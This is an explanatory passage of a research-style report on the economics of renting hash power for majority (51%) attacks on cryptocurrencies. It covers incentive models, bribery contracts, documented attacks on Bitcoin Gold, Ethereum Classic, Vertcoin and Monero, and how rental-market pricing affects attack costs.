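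Gans and Halaburda first assume that the network does not adjust mining difficulty during the attack, then show that the result holds even if it does. The result fails if new miners who are as efficient as the existing ones join the honest chain immediately, because the attacker then needs more hash power than the coin had before the attack, and the attack costs money again. Budish describes the possible gain as slight.

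The assumption about price matters most for the owners, because the rent in the model covers the profit they give up during the attack but not any lasting fall in the value of their machines. The attack could become very expensive if owners demanded full compensation for that fall, but small owners have little reason to demand it, as the inequality shows. Gans and Halaburda accept that an expected price fall could deter an attacker who remains invested in the network, but they call the evidence for this mixed.

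### Bribes that software enforces

Bonneau's direct payments required the attacker and the miners to trust each other. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out when set conditions are met, can remove that need. *Smart Contracts and Bribes*, on the blog Bentham's Gaze, presents three such contracts designed by McCorry, Hicks and Meiklejohn.

One bribery contract pays miners to rewrite the history of Ethereum, which still used proof of work at the time. The attacker deposits the bribe in the contract, and the first bribed miner includes the contract in a block on the new chain. The contract checks that this block is in the right place and that the new history meets the attacker's conditions, then pays the miner automatically. The miner can read the contract's code beforehand and confirm that it will pay.

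Another contract pays miners in one currency to damage another. For example, it can pay ether to miners who produce empty Bitcoin blocks, so that Bitcoin stops processing payments. Checking that a block is empty cost about $0.50. Paying in a different currency avoids a problem with bribes paid in the attacked coin, which may be worth little after a successful attack. But it doesn't protect the value of the miner's hardware, so a large owner would still have reason to refuse.

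Later researchers have adapted the method. *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools* (2025) describes a contract through which one mining pool bribes others to produce a rival to a particular block, which wastes the work behind the original. The contract pays when a pool submits proof of the rival block. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents three working contracts for Ethereum as it has run since mining ended. The details of these bribes are public, which gives defenders some warning, but the paper notes that an attacker could use cryptography to hide them. The contracts show that such bribes are technically possible, but they don't establish that miners would accept them.

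### Owners who gain when the coin falls

A short position in the coin can turn an owner's loss from an attack into a gain. Suppose the attack in the earlier illustration halves the coin's price, and the owner of 30% of the hardware expects to lose $9 million. A short position of $18 million would earn $9 million and cancel the loss. With a short position of $30 million, the owner would make a net gain of $6 million and might rent to the attacker at a discount. Short positions matter mainly for large owners, since small owners already have little reason to refuse.

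An attacker can also combine a short position with a double-spend. In Newman's example, the attacker buys a batch of coins, borrows a second batch of the same size and sells both. The attack reverses the sale of the first batch, and the attacker uses the recovered coins to repay the lender. The money from selling the first batch covers its purchase price, so the proceeds from the borrowed coins are all profit, before the cost of the attack.

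Farokhnia and Goharshady argued in 2024 that Bitcoin's large market in derivatives, contracts tied to its price, makes sabotage profitable. They estimated that enough hardware to control a majority of mining power would cost $6.77 billion, less than a thousandth of the annual trade in those derivatives. The DSHR's Blog post *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (2025) accepts their technical analysis but doubts that anyone could carry out the plan. It calculates that an attacker who spends about $7.5 billion, wants to earn twice that and causes a 20% fall in the price would need a short position of about $83 billion. That is roughly one and a half times the previous year's peak value of all open bitcoin options, which the post puts at $56 billion.

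The attacker would also have to keep the short position open until the attack succeeded. Exchanges close a short position that relies heavily on borrowed money if the price rises too far. According to the blog, in nine months of 2025, exchanges would have closed a position opened on the first day with tenfold leverage before the month ended. Even a successful attacker might not collect the full profit, because exchanges can reduce the winners' gains when the losers cannot pay.

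The shortage of contracts may be less severe than the blog suggests. For regulated exchanges, the blog counts only bitcoin futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which peaked below $20 billion. Kaiko's *Measuring Risk in Crypto Options* reports that options on a single fund, BlackRock's iShares Bitcoin Trust, reached $53.3 billion in October 2025.

A sudden price rise is also less of a danger to an attacker who rents a majority of the hash power, because the attack could be over in hours. The blog's attacker has only 30% and may need 34 days. But nobody can rent a majority of Bitcoin's hash power, and the smaller coins that are easy to attack have much smaller derivatives markets. An attacker will therefore struggle to find both cheap hash power and a large market for short positions in the same coin.

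### The marketplace operator

A marketplace operator that owns few machines bears almost none of the stock loss and earns commission on rentals. MiningBoard lists the commission as about 2% on NiceHash, paid by the owner, and 3% on Mining Rig Rentals, paid by the renter. The operator therefore earns $2,000 to $3,000 when an attacker spends $100,000 on hash power.

Unlike a small owner, the operator may be able to stop an attack by itself, because it can cancel the whole order. An attack puts its future commission at risk. Suppose customers spend $1 million a year on renting hash power for a small coin, and the operator takes 2%. If the coin disappears and those customers leave, the operator loses $20,000 a year, ten times the $2,000 it earns from a $100,000 attack. An operator that looked only one year ahead would refuse the attacker if the attack had more than a 10% chance of destroying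 the coin.

A rental marketplace loses less from an attack on one coin if its customers move to another. NiceHash covers about 35 mining algorithms and Mining Rig Rentals about 60, so neither depends on any one small coin, but both need a steady supply of coins that people want to mine with rented machines. An operator therefore has more to fear from legal trouble, or from a series of attacks that discredits small coins in general, than from a single attack.

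The threat of attack also creates business for the operator. In a 2020 statement quoted by CoinGeek, NiceHash recommended that small proof-of-work networks regularly rent hash power from it to stay safe, and wrote that the coins they mined could cover almost the entire cost. It had made a similar offer earlier, according to The Block's *NiceHash downplays its DASH hashrate control, invites smaller miners to join*. This may be good advice for a small network, but the operator can also earn commission from both sides if a victim responds to an attack by renting hash power.

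NiceHash has consistently denied that it supports majority attacks. In a statement reported by Forkast in 2020, it compared itself to an internet provider, which cannot guarantee that all its traffic is harmless, and argued that a coin's community and creators are responsible for its security. Benjamin Sauter, a lawyer for the Ethereum Classic developer ETC Labs, told Forkast that renting out hash power was not a problem in itself, but that a marketplace that did not track its customers was "part of the problem". The comparison is weak in one respect, since a hash-power marketplace sees every order and can compare its size with that of the network it targets.

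A seller that also mines has more reason to be careful. Braiins does not let individual miners sell hash power on its marketplace, and its *Fees* lists a zero commission during the beta period. To the extent that Braiins sells the output of its own machines, it bears the stock loss that NiceHash leaves to others.

### Owners with enough at stake to refuse

The inequality predicts that large owners will refuse, and Budish cites evidence that Bitcoin mining is concentrated rather than spread across a thousand equal owners. DSHR's Blog estimates that a miner with 30% of Bitcoin's hash power would lose nearly $2 billion by attacking it, mostly in income lost during a year-long 20% fall in Bitcoin's price. The blog adds that Bitmain makes about 82% of mining machines and controls, or has close ties with, all the major pools. Companies in this position have strong reasons to protect Bitcoin, and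 they could notice an attack early.

A few large owners may be able to block an attack by agreeing to refuse the attacker. In one of Newman's examples, where a quarter of the hash power is honest from the start, two miners with 15% each could do this. Large mining companies are also easier to sue or prosecute. Newman expects that organising such an attack would count as market manipulation in the United States, and that taking part might also bring liability.

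This protection is weak for small coins whose miners can switch to a larger one. Large owners may also stop caring about a coin's future. DSHR's Blog suggests that a big miner with fully depreciated machines might consider an attack just before Bitcoin's reward halves in 2028, but that others would probably identify the culprit.

Pools can help small owners act together, because a pool manager decides what thousands of machines work on. A pool with 30% of the hash power could stop an attack as effectively as a single owner of that size. But Newman points out that the manager does not bear the members' losses. If the manager earns 1% of the pool's profits, its expected loss in the earlier illustration is about $90,000 instead of $9 million. The manager also risks losing members, but the F2Pool case suggests that miners do not always leave a pool that misbehaves.

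Repeated dealing can restrain people who would cheat a stranger. In Budish's version of the standard model, two parties each earn τ per period while they cooperate, and one of them can earn b by cheating once, after which cooperation ends. Cheating does not pay if:

b − τ ≤ δτ / (1 − δ)

Here δ is the value today of a dollar earned in the next period. If an owner earns $100 a week from a regular customer and the weekly δ is 0.99, the owner will turn down any one-off deal that would end the relationship unless it brings in more than $9,900 above the owner's usual income.

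An owner who sells through an order book has no regular customers to lose, and competition keeps τ close to zero. The victims of an attack can hardly tell which owners supplied the machines, and the next buyer has no reason to ask.

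## What happened when attackers rented hash power?

Attackers have taken over several small cryptocurrencies, and they seem to have rented much of the hash power they used. The evidence of rental is mostly indirect, such as a jump in rental prices during an attack, or a marketplace's servers sending out work on blocks that nobody else has seen. In the earliest cases, observers had little evidence except a sudden burst of hash power.

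### Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic, 2018 and 2019

Bitcoin Gold split from Bitcoin in 2017 and adopted a mining algorithm that ran on GPUs. Between 16 and 19 May 2018, attackers repeatedly double-spent its coins at exchanges, some of which accepted deposits after fewer than five blocks. The coin's developers traced more than 388,000 coins, worth about $18 million, to a single address, according to Security Affairs' *Bitcoin Gold hit by double-spend attack, exchanges lose over $18 million*. That total may overstate the theft, because the Bitcoin Gold team said at the time that it could count the attacks but could not tell how many had succeeded.

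The claim that the attackers rented their hash power is less well supported than its frequent repetition suggests. CryptoGlobe (2018) reported as fact that they rented it from NiceHash, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto Spat Sees BTG Delisted from Exchange After Attack* reported only that an attacker "is said to have" done so. The developers' statement does not mention rental and gives no figure for the hash power or its cost. It points instead to Zcash, which used the same algorithm and had about ten times as much hash power, so the attacker could also have been a Zcash miner who switched coins for a few days.

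Bitcoin Gold's price fell after the attack. The $18 million estimate works out to about $46 per coin. In September 2018, the exchange Bittrex dropped the coin because the developers would not compensate it for 12,372 stolen coins. Bittrex claimed $250,000, or about $20 per coin. Other cryptocurrencies also lost value that summer, so the attack probably explains only part of the fall.

Attackers hit Ethereum Classic, the smaller of two networks formed when Ethereum split in 2016, between 5 and 8 January 2019. Coinbase counted 15 reorganisations, events in which a network replaces its latest blocks with a rival chain. Twelve of them contained double-spends, totalling 219,500 coins worth about $1.1 million, Crowdfund Insider reported. An analyst found that one private mining pool jumped from about 300 billion guesses per second to 3,263 billion on 6 January, then dropped back, according to The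 Next Web's *Ethereum Classic hackers steal over $1.1M with 51% attacks* (2019).

A tenfold jump that lasts only hours is consistent with either a rental or an Ethereum miner redirecting its own machines, since Ethereum used the same algorithm and had about 22 times as much hash power as Ethereum Classic. BreakerMag's *The Ethereum Classic 51% Attack Is the Height of Crypto-Irony* called the use of rented capacity highly likely but not yet clear. CryptoNewz's *Ethereum Classic Under Attack* reported that Ethereum Classic's price fell by more than 8% in a day.

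### Watching for attacks as they happen

Such attacks are hard to study afterwards. Victims have a reason to keep quiet, because an exchange that admits a loss may look insolvent. Nobody can detect an attack later unless someone recorded the blocks the network discarded. The MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *51% Attacks* describes a monitoring system that researchers built to address this problem. James Lovejoy, one of the researchers, made the system the subject of his master's thesis, *An empirical analysis of chain reorganizations and double-spend attacks* (2020).

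The system monitors many cryptocurrencies and records every reorganisation. It then compares the discarded blocks with their replacements to find coins that went to a different recipient in each version. It uses rental prices at the time to estimate what the attacker would have paid to rent the hash power. It produces this estimate for every attack, including those by attackers who owned their machines, so the estimate alone does not show that anyone rented hash power.

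The depth of a reorganisation helps to separate attacks from accidents. Two miners sometimes find a block at almost the same moment, which causes a harmless reorganisation of one or two blocks, but attacks go much deeper. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* reports that the system monitored 20 coins between July 2019 and February 2020 and found 18 double-spend attacks on four of them. Over 2019 and 2020, the system recorded more than 40 reorganisations of at least six blocks, some of them hundreds of blocks deep. The MIT Digital Currency Initiative found evidence of rented hash power in only some of these reorganisations.

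Some attackers took almost nothing. In July 2019, six attacks on Litecoin Cash reversed payments worth about $50,000, but an attack on Expanse reversed only $10. The researchers took the tiny sums as a sign that attacks on some coins are very cheap. The attackers may also have tried to steal more and failed.

An attack on the coin Vertcoin provides the most direct evidence that attackers rented hash power. On 30 November 2019, a Vertcoin miner noticed that the price of hash power for the coin's algorithm had risen sharply on NiceHash. *Vertcoin (VTC) was 51% attacked*, by the GitHub user metalicjames, includes a screenshot of a machine connected to NiceHash working on block 1,253,804 when the public chain had reached only block 1,253,800. NiceHash was therefore passing on work for a secret chain, and this was visible on the machine's console.

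After a warning from the same investigator, Bittrex closed its Vertcoin wallet. The next day the attacker's chain replaced 603 blocks, three more than Bittrex required before it accepted a deposit, but reversed payments worth only $29. metalicjames suggested that the attacker had either targeted Bittrex and given up on the theft when the wallet closed, or wanted to sabotage the coin or test the method. While the attacker was preparing, mining on the public chain became easier, which suggests that its hash power had fallen. The investigator thought the attacker had probably outbid honest miners for machines they normally rented. If so, some owners' machines switched from supporting the coin to attacking it because the attacker paid more, probably without most of those owners knowing.

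Attackers hit Bitcoin Gold again on 23 and 24 January 2020, reversing payments worth about $72,000 in total with two reorganisations of about 15 blocks each. The exchange Binance, which had let customers withdraw after 12 blocks, raised the requirement to 20. At NiceHash prices, each reorganisation cost about $1,700 and earned roughly that much in block rewards. This time, CriptoNoticias reported, Bitcoin Gold's developers wrote that the evidence showed the hash power had come through NiceHash, though their announcement did not include that evidence. They also thought that exchanges' risk controls had probably defeated one or both attempts. The coin's price rose after the news, according to Bambrough's *Bitcoin Rival Suffers Devastating Attack* (2020).

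The following month, the monitoring system recorded eight more reorganisations of Bitcoin Gold, several of which seemed to be counterattacks that restored an earlier payment. In one exchange, the two sides made four moves in turn. Nobody has identified them, so one person may have been testing both roles.

### Ethereum Classic in August 2020

The attack on Ethereum Classic that began on 31 July 2020 was much larger. The data company Bitquery reconstructed it in *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack*. A fault in its node's software had made the node reject the attacker's blocks, so Bitquery still had the chain that most of the network had discarded and could compare it with the attacker's.

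The attacker first withdrew about 807,000 coins from an exchange, probably OKEx, into five wallets. On the afternoon of 31 July the attacker began mining in secret, and within about an hour had added payments to the hidden blocks that moved all the coins to other wallets they controlled. The attacker spent the next nine hours sending the same coins back to the exchange in small amounts on the public chain. This left them hours to sell the credited balance and withdraw the proceeds. Early on 1 August the attacker published more than 3,500 hidden blocks, which erased the deposits. The double-spent coins were worth about $5.6 million.

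The evidence of rental is again a price. NiceHash's price for the algorithm roughly doubled when the attack began, reached a record and fell back when the attack ended. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic 51% Chain Attack July 31, 2020* accepts that this could be chance, but so close a match in timing makes coincidence unlikely. Bitquery then estimated the cost from the price of 5 bitcoin per day for a trillion guesses per second:

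5 bitcoin × ½ day × 7 trillion guesses per second = 17.5 bitcoin

That came to $170,000 to $192,000 at the exchange rates Bitquery used. The calculation assumes the attacker bought everything on offer, so the actual cost could have been lower.

The second attack began on 5 August and ended the next morning with a reorganisation of 4,236 blocks. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* concluded that the same attacker was responsible, because the coins came from wallets used in the first attack. The attacker tried to double-spend 465,444 coins and, by Bitquery's count, succeeded with about 238,000, worth $1.68 million. The exchange Bitfinex bore most of that loss. Bitquery wrote that the hash power "probably" came from NiceHash again. On 29 August, a third attack replaced more than 7,000 blocks, or about two days of mining, according to The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another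 51% attack* (2020).

The coin's price did not collapse between the first two attacks. Bitquery's dollar figures work out to about $6.90 a coin in the first attack and $7.10 in the second. The conversions are rough, but they suggest little or no loss of confidence in the days between.

For three of the attacks, there are estimates of both the cost and the block rewards:

| Attack | Estimated rental cost | Block rewards earned | Payments reversed |
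|---|---|---|---|
| Vertcoin, December 2019 | 0.5 to 1 bitcoin | 0.44 bitcoin | $29 |
| Bitcoin Gold, January 2020 (two reorganisations) | about $1,700 each | about $1,700 each | about $72,000 in total |
| Ethereum Classic, 31 July 2020 | $170,000 to $192,000 | about $90,000 | $5.6 million |

The rewards covered a large part of the cost each time, much as Budish's theory predicts. A formula in *Double-Spend Counterattacks* helps to explain the rest:

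net cost = (κ + Δ) × e × p

- κ is the fraction by which the attacker's own demand raises the rental price.
- Δ is the fraction by which the coin's price falls.
- e is the number of blocks in the attack.
- p is the reward for one block.

In July 2020 the attacker paid about double the usual price, so κ was about 1. If the coin kept its value, the net cost under the formula was about equal to the block rewards, or $90,000. Bitquery's figures give a net cost of $80,000 to $100,000. The attacker's loss was therefore mainly the premium paid to machine owners, and it was less than 2% of $5.6 million.

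### Who should have stopped it?

ETC Labs, a company that developed Ethereum Classic, wanted rental platforms to identify their customers. Its chief executive, Terry Culver, told Forkast that the hash-rental market was "totally anonymous" and described its platforms as money-laundering operations. Culver argued that a criminal could pay for hash power with stolen bitcoin and receive newly mined coins that had no history. This would work even if the criminal never reversed a payment, which is a reason to check all renters rather than only those who buy enough hash power for an attack. The roughly 27,000 coins mined in the first two attacks were still in the attacker's wallets when Bitquery published its findings.

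As the previous section described, NiceHash replied that a coin's own community was responsible for its security. Bitcoin Gold's experience that summer gives this some support. An attacker spent nearly ten days secretly mining more than 1,300 blocks, then published them on 10 July 2020 to try to collect over 8,000 coins. According to The Block's *Bitcoin Gold devs say they stopped an 'extremely long' block reorganization attack* (2020), the developers had detected the attack early and privately given exchanges and mining pools a new version of the software. This version contained a checkpoint, a block that every valid chain had to include, so it automatically rejected the attacker's chain. The defence worked, but it required a small group of people to decide which chain was valid, which proof of work is supposed to make unnecessary.

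The Vertcoin case counts against NiceHash's position. An outsider recognised the attack from the price and from the work NiceHash's servers were sending out, which was on blocks that did not exist on the public chain. A marketplace could have done the same by comparing its outgoing work with the public chain, without knowing any customer's name.

Identity checks would not necessarily have stopped the thefts either. Most exchanges already required customers to prove who they were, and Bitquery pointed out that the exchanges in the second attack could identify the account holders behind the deposits. The attacker used those exchanges anyway, which suggests false or borrowed identities, or little fear of prosecution. Checks at the marketplace would have added a second chance to catch the attacker, but they could have failed for the same reasons.

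### Did prices fall far enough to hurt owners?

In *Cryptocurrency Value and 51% Attacks*, Shanaev, Shuraeva and colleagues (2019) tested how prices respond to majority attacks using event studies, which compare a price's movement around an event with the movement otherwise expected. Across 14 attacks on 13 coins, the attacked coin's price immediately fell by 12% to 15%. Prices had not returned to their earlier level a week later, according to *University researchers*, The Block's summary of the study.

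The study also found unusual price rises before the attacks, which the researchers took as evidence of pump-and-dump schemes (pushing up a price and then selling). Part of the fall may therefore have been the end of an artificial rise. The sample includes Bitcoin Gold, Verge and Litecoin Cash but not Ethereum Classic. It contains only attacks that became public, and an attack that an exchange kept quiet would presumably have moved the price less.

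If a 15% fall were permanent and hardware made up 40% of mining costs, a machine that could mine only that coin would lose 37.5% of its value. Most of the coins in these cases could be mined on the same machines as a larger coin, though, so the effect on the machines' owners was much smaller.

If a machine can mine either Ethereum or Ethereum Classic and earns $100 a week when Ethereum has 22 times as much hash power, Ethereum Classic accounts for about $4.35 of the weekly income available to it. A 15% fall in Ethereum Classic's price would therefore cost the owner about 65 cents a week. Renting the machine out for 12 hours at double the usual price, as in July 2020, would bring in an extra $7, so the fall would have to last about eleven weeks to wipe out that gain. A permanent fall would reduce the machine's value by 1.6%, which is more than the extra $7, but a small owner would suffer this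 loss whether or not they had rented to the attacker.

The measured price falls were large enough to hurt coin holders, but probably too small to influence owners who could use their machines to mine other coins. A week of price data cannot show whether the losses were permanent, which matters most for the value of the hardware.

### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In 2025 Qubic, a blockchain network, openly invited its miners to point their processors at Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency that people can mine on ordinary processors. Qubic kept the coins they mined. It reported selling them to pay the miners bonuses and to buy back and destroy some of its own QUBIC tokens, which reduces the supply and may support the price. The miners kept their machines and could leave at any time. The arrangement resembles the overpaying pool in Bonneau's 2016 analysis.

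In August 2025 Qubic announced a "51% takeover" of Monero. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, checked this claim against Monero's blocks. Monero hides who receives a mining reward, so they identified Qubic's blocks using a recurring pattern in them, the instructions Qubic's pool sent to miners, records that Monero users had collected, and keys that Qubic published each week, which let anyone identify its rewards. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 observed blocks (about 23%) to Qubic.

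Qubic's average share was about 23%. Its hourly share briefly passed 50% a few times, but its share never reached 51% over a whole day or week. Hourly figures are a poor guide to hash power because Monero adds only about 30 blocks an hour, so luck can easily move the share by several points.

Qubic disrupted the Monero network through selfish mining, in which a pool hides the blocks it finds, continues building on them and publishes them when other miners begin to catch up. The other miners' recent blocks then drop out of the chain, and their work is wasted. The deepest reported reorganisation came on 14 September 2025, when Qubic replaced 18 blocks, or about 70 minutes of history. Monero makes recipients wait ten blocks before they can spend coins they receive, which normally protects later payments from such changes. This reorganisation went deeper than ten blocks and invalidated 115 payments.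 By late September, no merchant had publicly reported losing money to a double-spend.

An 18-block reorganisation does not prove that Qubic had a majority of the hash power. A pool with 40% would have about a 5% chance of finding blocks as quickly as Qubic did that day, and Qubic had made many attempts.

Qubic's campaign earned less than ordinary mining would have. Lee and Kim identified ten periods of sustained selfish mining, in which Qubic had about 28% of the hash power. When Qubic and another miner published competing blocks at the same time, the other miners almost always built on the rival block, apparently because Qubic's arrived later. Under those conditions, standard theory predicts that a pool of this size will lose money by hiding blocks. Qubic recovered some of the loss afterwards because Monero makes mining easier when blocks arrive slowly, which gave it the equivalent of about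 462 extra blocks. Even so, over the ten periods and the intervals that followed them, it earned 11,045 blocks, 4% fewer than the roughly 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly.

Poor execution added to Qubic's losses. In at least eleven cases, its miners produced two competing blocks in the same position, so one was bound to be wasted. Monero users also intercepted Qubic's internal messages, reconstructed some of the hidden blocks and tried to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting the messages and later by leaving transactions out of the data it shared, which made its blocks impossible to reconstruct in time. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the users' efforts reduced Qubic's earnings.

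Monero's price ranged from about $236 to $343 between 1 August and 17 October 2025. It fell as much as about 20% below its starting level but ended the period only 1% down. QUBIC fell by 43%. If Qubic hoped to profit from lasting damage to Monero, there is no sign in these prices that it succeeded, though the publicity may have had some value.

Owners most likely joined for the bonuses. They risked little, since Monero kept its price and their processors could do other work. It is less clear why some of them left. Qubic's share varied between 24% and 38% across the ten periods, but Lee and Kim measured blocks, not miners' motives. The token's falling price may have contributed, because any earnings that miners kept in QUBIC lost value. The campaign shows that secrecy is not essential, since Qubic advertised what it was doing and the owners of a substantial share of Monero's hash power still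 took part.

### Why has Bitcoin escaped?

Nobody has publicly documented a double-spend of bitcoin through a majority attack. Someone double-spent bitcoin in 2013, but a software fault had split the network, and the attacker did not need a majority. Ethereum also escaped majority attacks while it was mined, but Ethereum Classic, which used the same mining algorithm, suffered several.

In *Reorgs on Bitcoin Gold*, Lovejoy (2020) attributes Bitcoin's safety to miners who invest heavily in equipment upfront and are reluctant to rent out much of their hash power, an explanation close to the asset-value deterrent. Schwab Asset Management's *Valuing Crypto Through the Lens of a 51% Attack* gives more weight to the physical difficulty of assembling enough machines and electricity, and estimates that the total cost may exceed what an attacker could extract.

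Other explanations have little to do with mining costs. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* suggests that very large payments may occur mostly between parties who know each other, or through exchanges that know their customers' legal names and could sue them. An attacker also needs custom software, and in 2020 even NiceHash's ordinary interface was hard to understand. But technical difficulty cannot explain much of the difference between coins, because the attackers of Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic overcame it.

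Two episodes suggest that Bitcoin's miners and exchanges care about its reputation. In 2014 a pool called Ghash.io exceeded half of Bitcoin's hash power. Its members threatened to leave, and it promised to stay below 40%. In 2019, after hackers stole $40 million in bitcoin from Binance, the exchange's chief executive considered recruiting large pools to reverse the theft by rewriting the chain, then abandoned the idea. Four pools had a majority of Bitcoin's hash power at the start of 2020, so an agreement among a handful of people might have been enough to rewrite it. But neither episode involved an anonymous renter or shows how small owners would respond to one.

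Owners' reluctance and a shortage of hash power for rent both protect Bitcoin, so their effects are hard to separate. Bitcoin Cash offers a partial test because its miners can switch to Bitcoin, so the asset-value deterrent should be weak. The MIT system monitored Bitcoin Cash and 19 other coins in 2019 and 2020 and found no double-spend on Bitcoin Cash. NiceHash offered only about a tenth of Bitcoin Cash's hash power in February 2020, so a shortage would explain why no renter attacked. It would not explain why the large Bitcoin pools did not attack, since a single one of them could have used more than three times Bitcoin Cash's entire hash power.

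## How much can an attacker rent on a thin spot market?

A marketplace can sell only the hash power that owners offer, and the price starts to rise well before a large buyer has rented it all. How fast it rises depends on how the market matches buyers with sellers.

### How a spot order is filled

Braiins' market for Bitcoin hash power ranks buyers' standing bids in an order book. According to Braiins' *FAQ's*, hash power goes to the highest bid first and, between equal bids, to the older one. The software repeats this matching continuously, so buyers can lose hash power they are already receiving to someone who bids more. To get hash power, a buyer has to outbid the lowest bid that still receives any, and Braiins provides a button that moves a buyer's bid just above it.

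NiceHash runs a similar auction but also sells fixed orders, which reserve hash power at a set price. In 2018 xur17, the creator of the attack-cost website Crypto51, wrote that fixed orders typically covered about 30% of NiceHash's supply for up to 24 hours. An attacker could reserve that share but would have to keep outbidding rivals for the rest.

Every seller has an ask, the lowest price at which it will rent out its machines. Owners on Mining Rig Rentals post theirs. Owners on NiceHash take the market rate or disconnect, and MiningBoard advises them to disconnect when that rate falls below what the best mining pool pays. A buyer therefore has to offer the last seller it needs at least what that seller's machines would earn elsewhere. Bissias and colleagues found that miners move quickly to the coin that pays most, so the alternative is usually the largest coin the machines can mine. For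 example, someone renting machines to attack Bitcoin Cash has to offer at least what the machines would earn mining Bitcoin.

The price of hash power rises with the size of the order because few miners are ready to rent out their machines. Xie, the founder of the trading tool HodlBot, wrote in 2019 that most of the world's hash power was not for rent. Once a buyer has rented the machines already connected to a marketplace, it has to offer more to attract owners who would rather not bother, or who have switched off because mining does not cover their electricity. If every miner were ready to rent, the price would hardly rise, since owners of similar machines give up similar mining income.

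### What a large order costs

A supply curve shows how much sellers offer at each price. The simplest one that slopes upwards is a straight line:

p(Q) = p0(1 + Q/K)

- Q is the amount of hash power the buyer takes.
- p(Q) is the price that attracts the last unit of it.
- p0 is the quoted price, which is enough for the first unit.
- K is the amount at which the price has doubled.

If the quoted price is $10 per unit per hour and K is 100 units, a buyer who wants 50 units (K/2) has to pay $15 for the last one. At the quoted price, all 50 would cost $500 an hour. If each seller gets its own asking price, prices rise evenly from $10 to $15 and the total is $625 an hour, 25% more than at the quoted price. If every seller gets the final price, the total is $750, or 50% more. Individual contracts on Mining Rig Rentals are closer to the first case. A single large bid on an order book is closer to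 the second, because the buyer pays its bid price for every unit it receives.

When all sellers get the final price, each extra unit also raises the price of the earlier ones. The 51st unit costs about $15 and adds 10 cents to the price of each of the other 50, so it raises the hourly bill by about $20.

Real supply is less regular than a straight line, and at some point it runs out. Some of the idle machines on Mining Rig Rentals are presumably in the highest-priced part of the supply, because their owners ask more than renters will pay.

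### Why attack-cost tables mislead

Crypto51 lists the estimated cost of attacking various coins for an hour, calculated by multiplying NiceHash's quoted price by the hash power needed to match each network. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* calls the site well known but sometimes unreliable, and journalists have often repeated its figures. After the August 2020 attacks on Ethereum Classic, Forkast reported that an hour-long attack would cost over $513,000 on Bitcoin and about $3,800 on Ethereum Classic.

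Nobody could have bought the Bitcoin attack for that sum. When CriptoNoticias reported a version of the figure from a different date, $608,906, NiceHash could supply only 2% of the hash power required. The other 98% was not for sale there, so it had no price. Crypto51 acknowledges that NiceHash lacks enough hash power to attack most larger coins and lists the available percentage next to each cost, but the cost is easier to quote without the percentage.

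Where enough hash power is on offer, the table makes two errors that skew the cost in opposite directions. It prices the whole order at the first unit's price, as Xie pointed out, which makes the attack look too cheap. It also leaves out the block rewards the attacker earns, which can reduce the cost by up to 80%, according to Crypto51. In the example above, the table would show $500 an hour, but an attacker who had to pay all sellers the final price would spend $750. If the quoted price equaled ordinary mining income and the coin kept its price, the rewards would return about $500 of that. The attack would then cost $250 an hour, all of it from the rise in the rental price.

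In November 2026 MiningBoard listed a NiceHash rate of about 0.54 bitcoin per day for one exahash per second (EH/s), or a billion billion guesses per second. It put Bitcoin's total hash power at about 1,050 EH/s and Bitcoin Cash's at 3.48 EH/s. By the same method, renting matching hash power for an hour would cost 23.5 bitcoin for Bitcoin and 0.08 bitcoin for Bitcoin Cash. Newly mined coins, at 18.75 bitcoin an hour, would cover about 80% of the cost for Bitcoin. Braiins caps each bid at 1 bitcoin. At the NiceHash rate, that would match Bitcoin's network for two and a half minutes or Bitcoin Cash's for nearly 13 hours, if sellers offered that much hash power.

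An hour is also an arbitrary length for an attack, since an attacker with a bare majority needs far longer to succeed than one with a larger majority. The table below uses Budish's durations for an attack that must undo two hours of a chain with ten-minute blocks. The last column adds the straight-line supply curve, assuming that matching the network takes half of K and that all sellers get the final price.

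| Rented hash power, as a multiple of the honest miners' | Average duration | Cost at the quoted price, in block rewards | Cost with rising prices, in block rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 9.4 hours | 59 | 91 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 hours | 24 | 38 |
| 1.33 | 2.6 hours | 20 | 34 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 hours | 20 | 35 |
| 2 | 2.0 hours | 24 | 49 |

Rising prices make the cheapest attack about two-thirds more expensive but hardly change how much hash power it uses, which is still roughly a third more than the honest miners have. If the market can supply only 5% more than the honest miners have, the attack takes over nine hours instead of two and a half and costs nearly three times as much.

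### How much of a network is for rent?

The shares of various networks that a buyer could rent on NiceHash in 2019 and 2020 differed enormously:

| Coin | Date | NiceHash's supply as a share of the network's hash power |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | February 2020 | 0.5% |
| Ethereum (then still mined) | February 2020 | 2% |
| Bitcoin Cash | February 2020 | about 10% |
| Dash, Bitcoin Gold | February 2019 | between 20% and 50% |
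| Ethereum Classic | February 2019 | between 50% and 100% |
| ETP | February 2019 | 2,100% |
| Expanse | February 2020 | 7,000% |

The 2020 figures come from *Double-Spend Counterattacks* and the 2019 figures from Xie, who grouped coins by how much NiceHash would have to grow before an attacker could rent enough hash power to attack them. Attackers later double-spent two coins with shares below 100%, Bitcoin Gold within a year of Xie's article and Ethereum Classic within 18 months, apparently with rented hash power in both cases. A share above 50% can be enough for an attack if the rented machines would otherwise have been mining the target coin.

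These shares are too old to apply to today's networks. Bitcoin has about ten times the hash power it had in February 2020, while Bitcoin Cash has lost more than a quarter of its hash power. If NiceHash still offered the 0.5 EH/s it did then for their shared algorithm, that would be 0.05% of Bitcoin's hash power and 14% of Bitcoin Cash's. If its supply had grown in line with Bitcoin's hash power, it would offer about 5 EH/s, or 0.5% of Bitcoin's hash power and one and a half times Bitcoin Cash's. Under either assumption, a renter would fall far short of a majority on Bitcoin. Whether a renter could attack Bitcoin Cash depends on how much the rental market has grown.

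Ethereum Classic has moved in the other direction. By Bitquery's estimate, the attacker of July 2020 rented capacity for about 7 trillion guesses per second. MiningBoard's figures imply that the network now makes about 193 trillion, so the same rental would provide less than 4% of its hash power. This percentage is rough, since the shares MiningBoard gives for the network's five largest pools add up to 139%.

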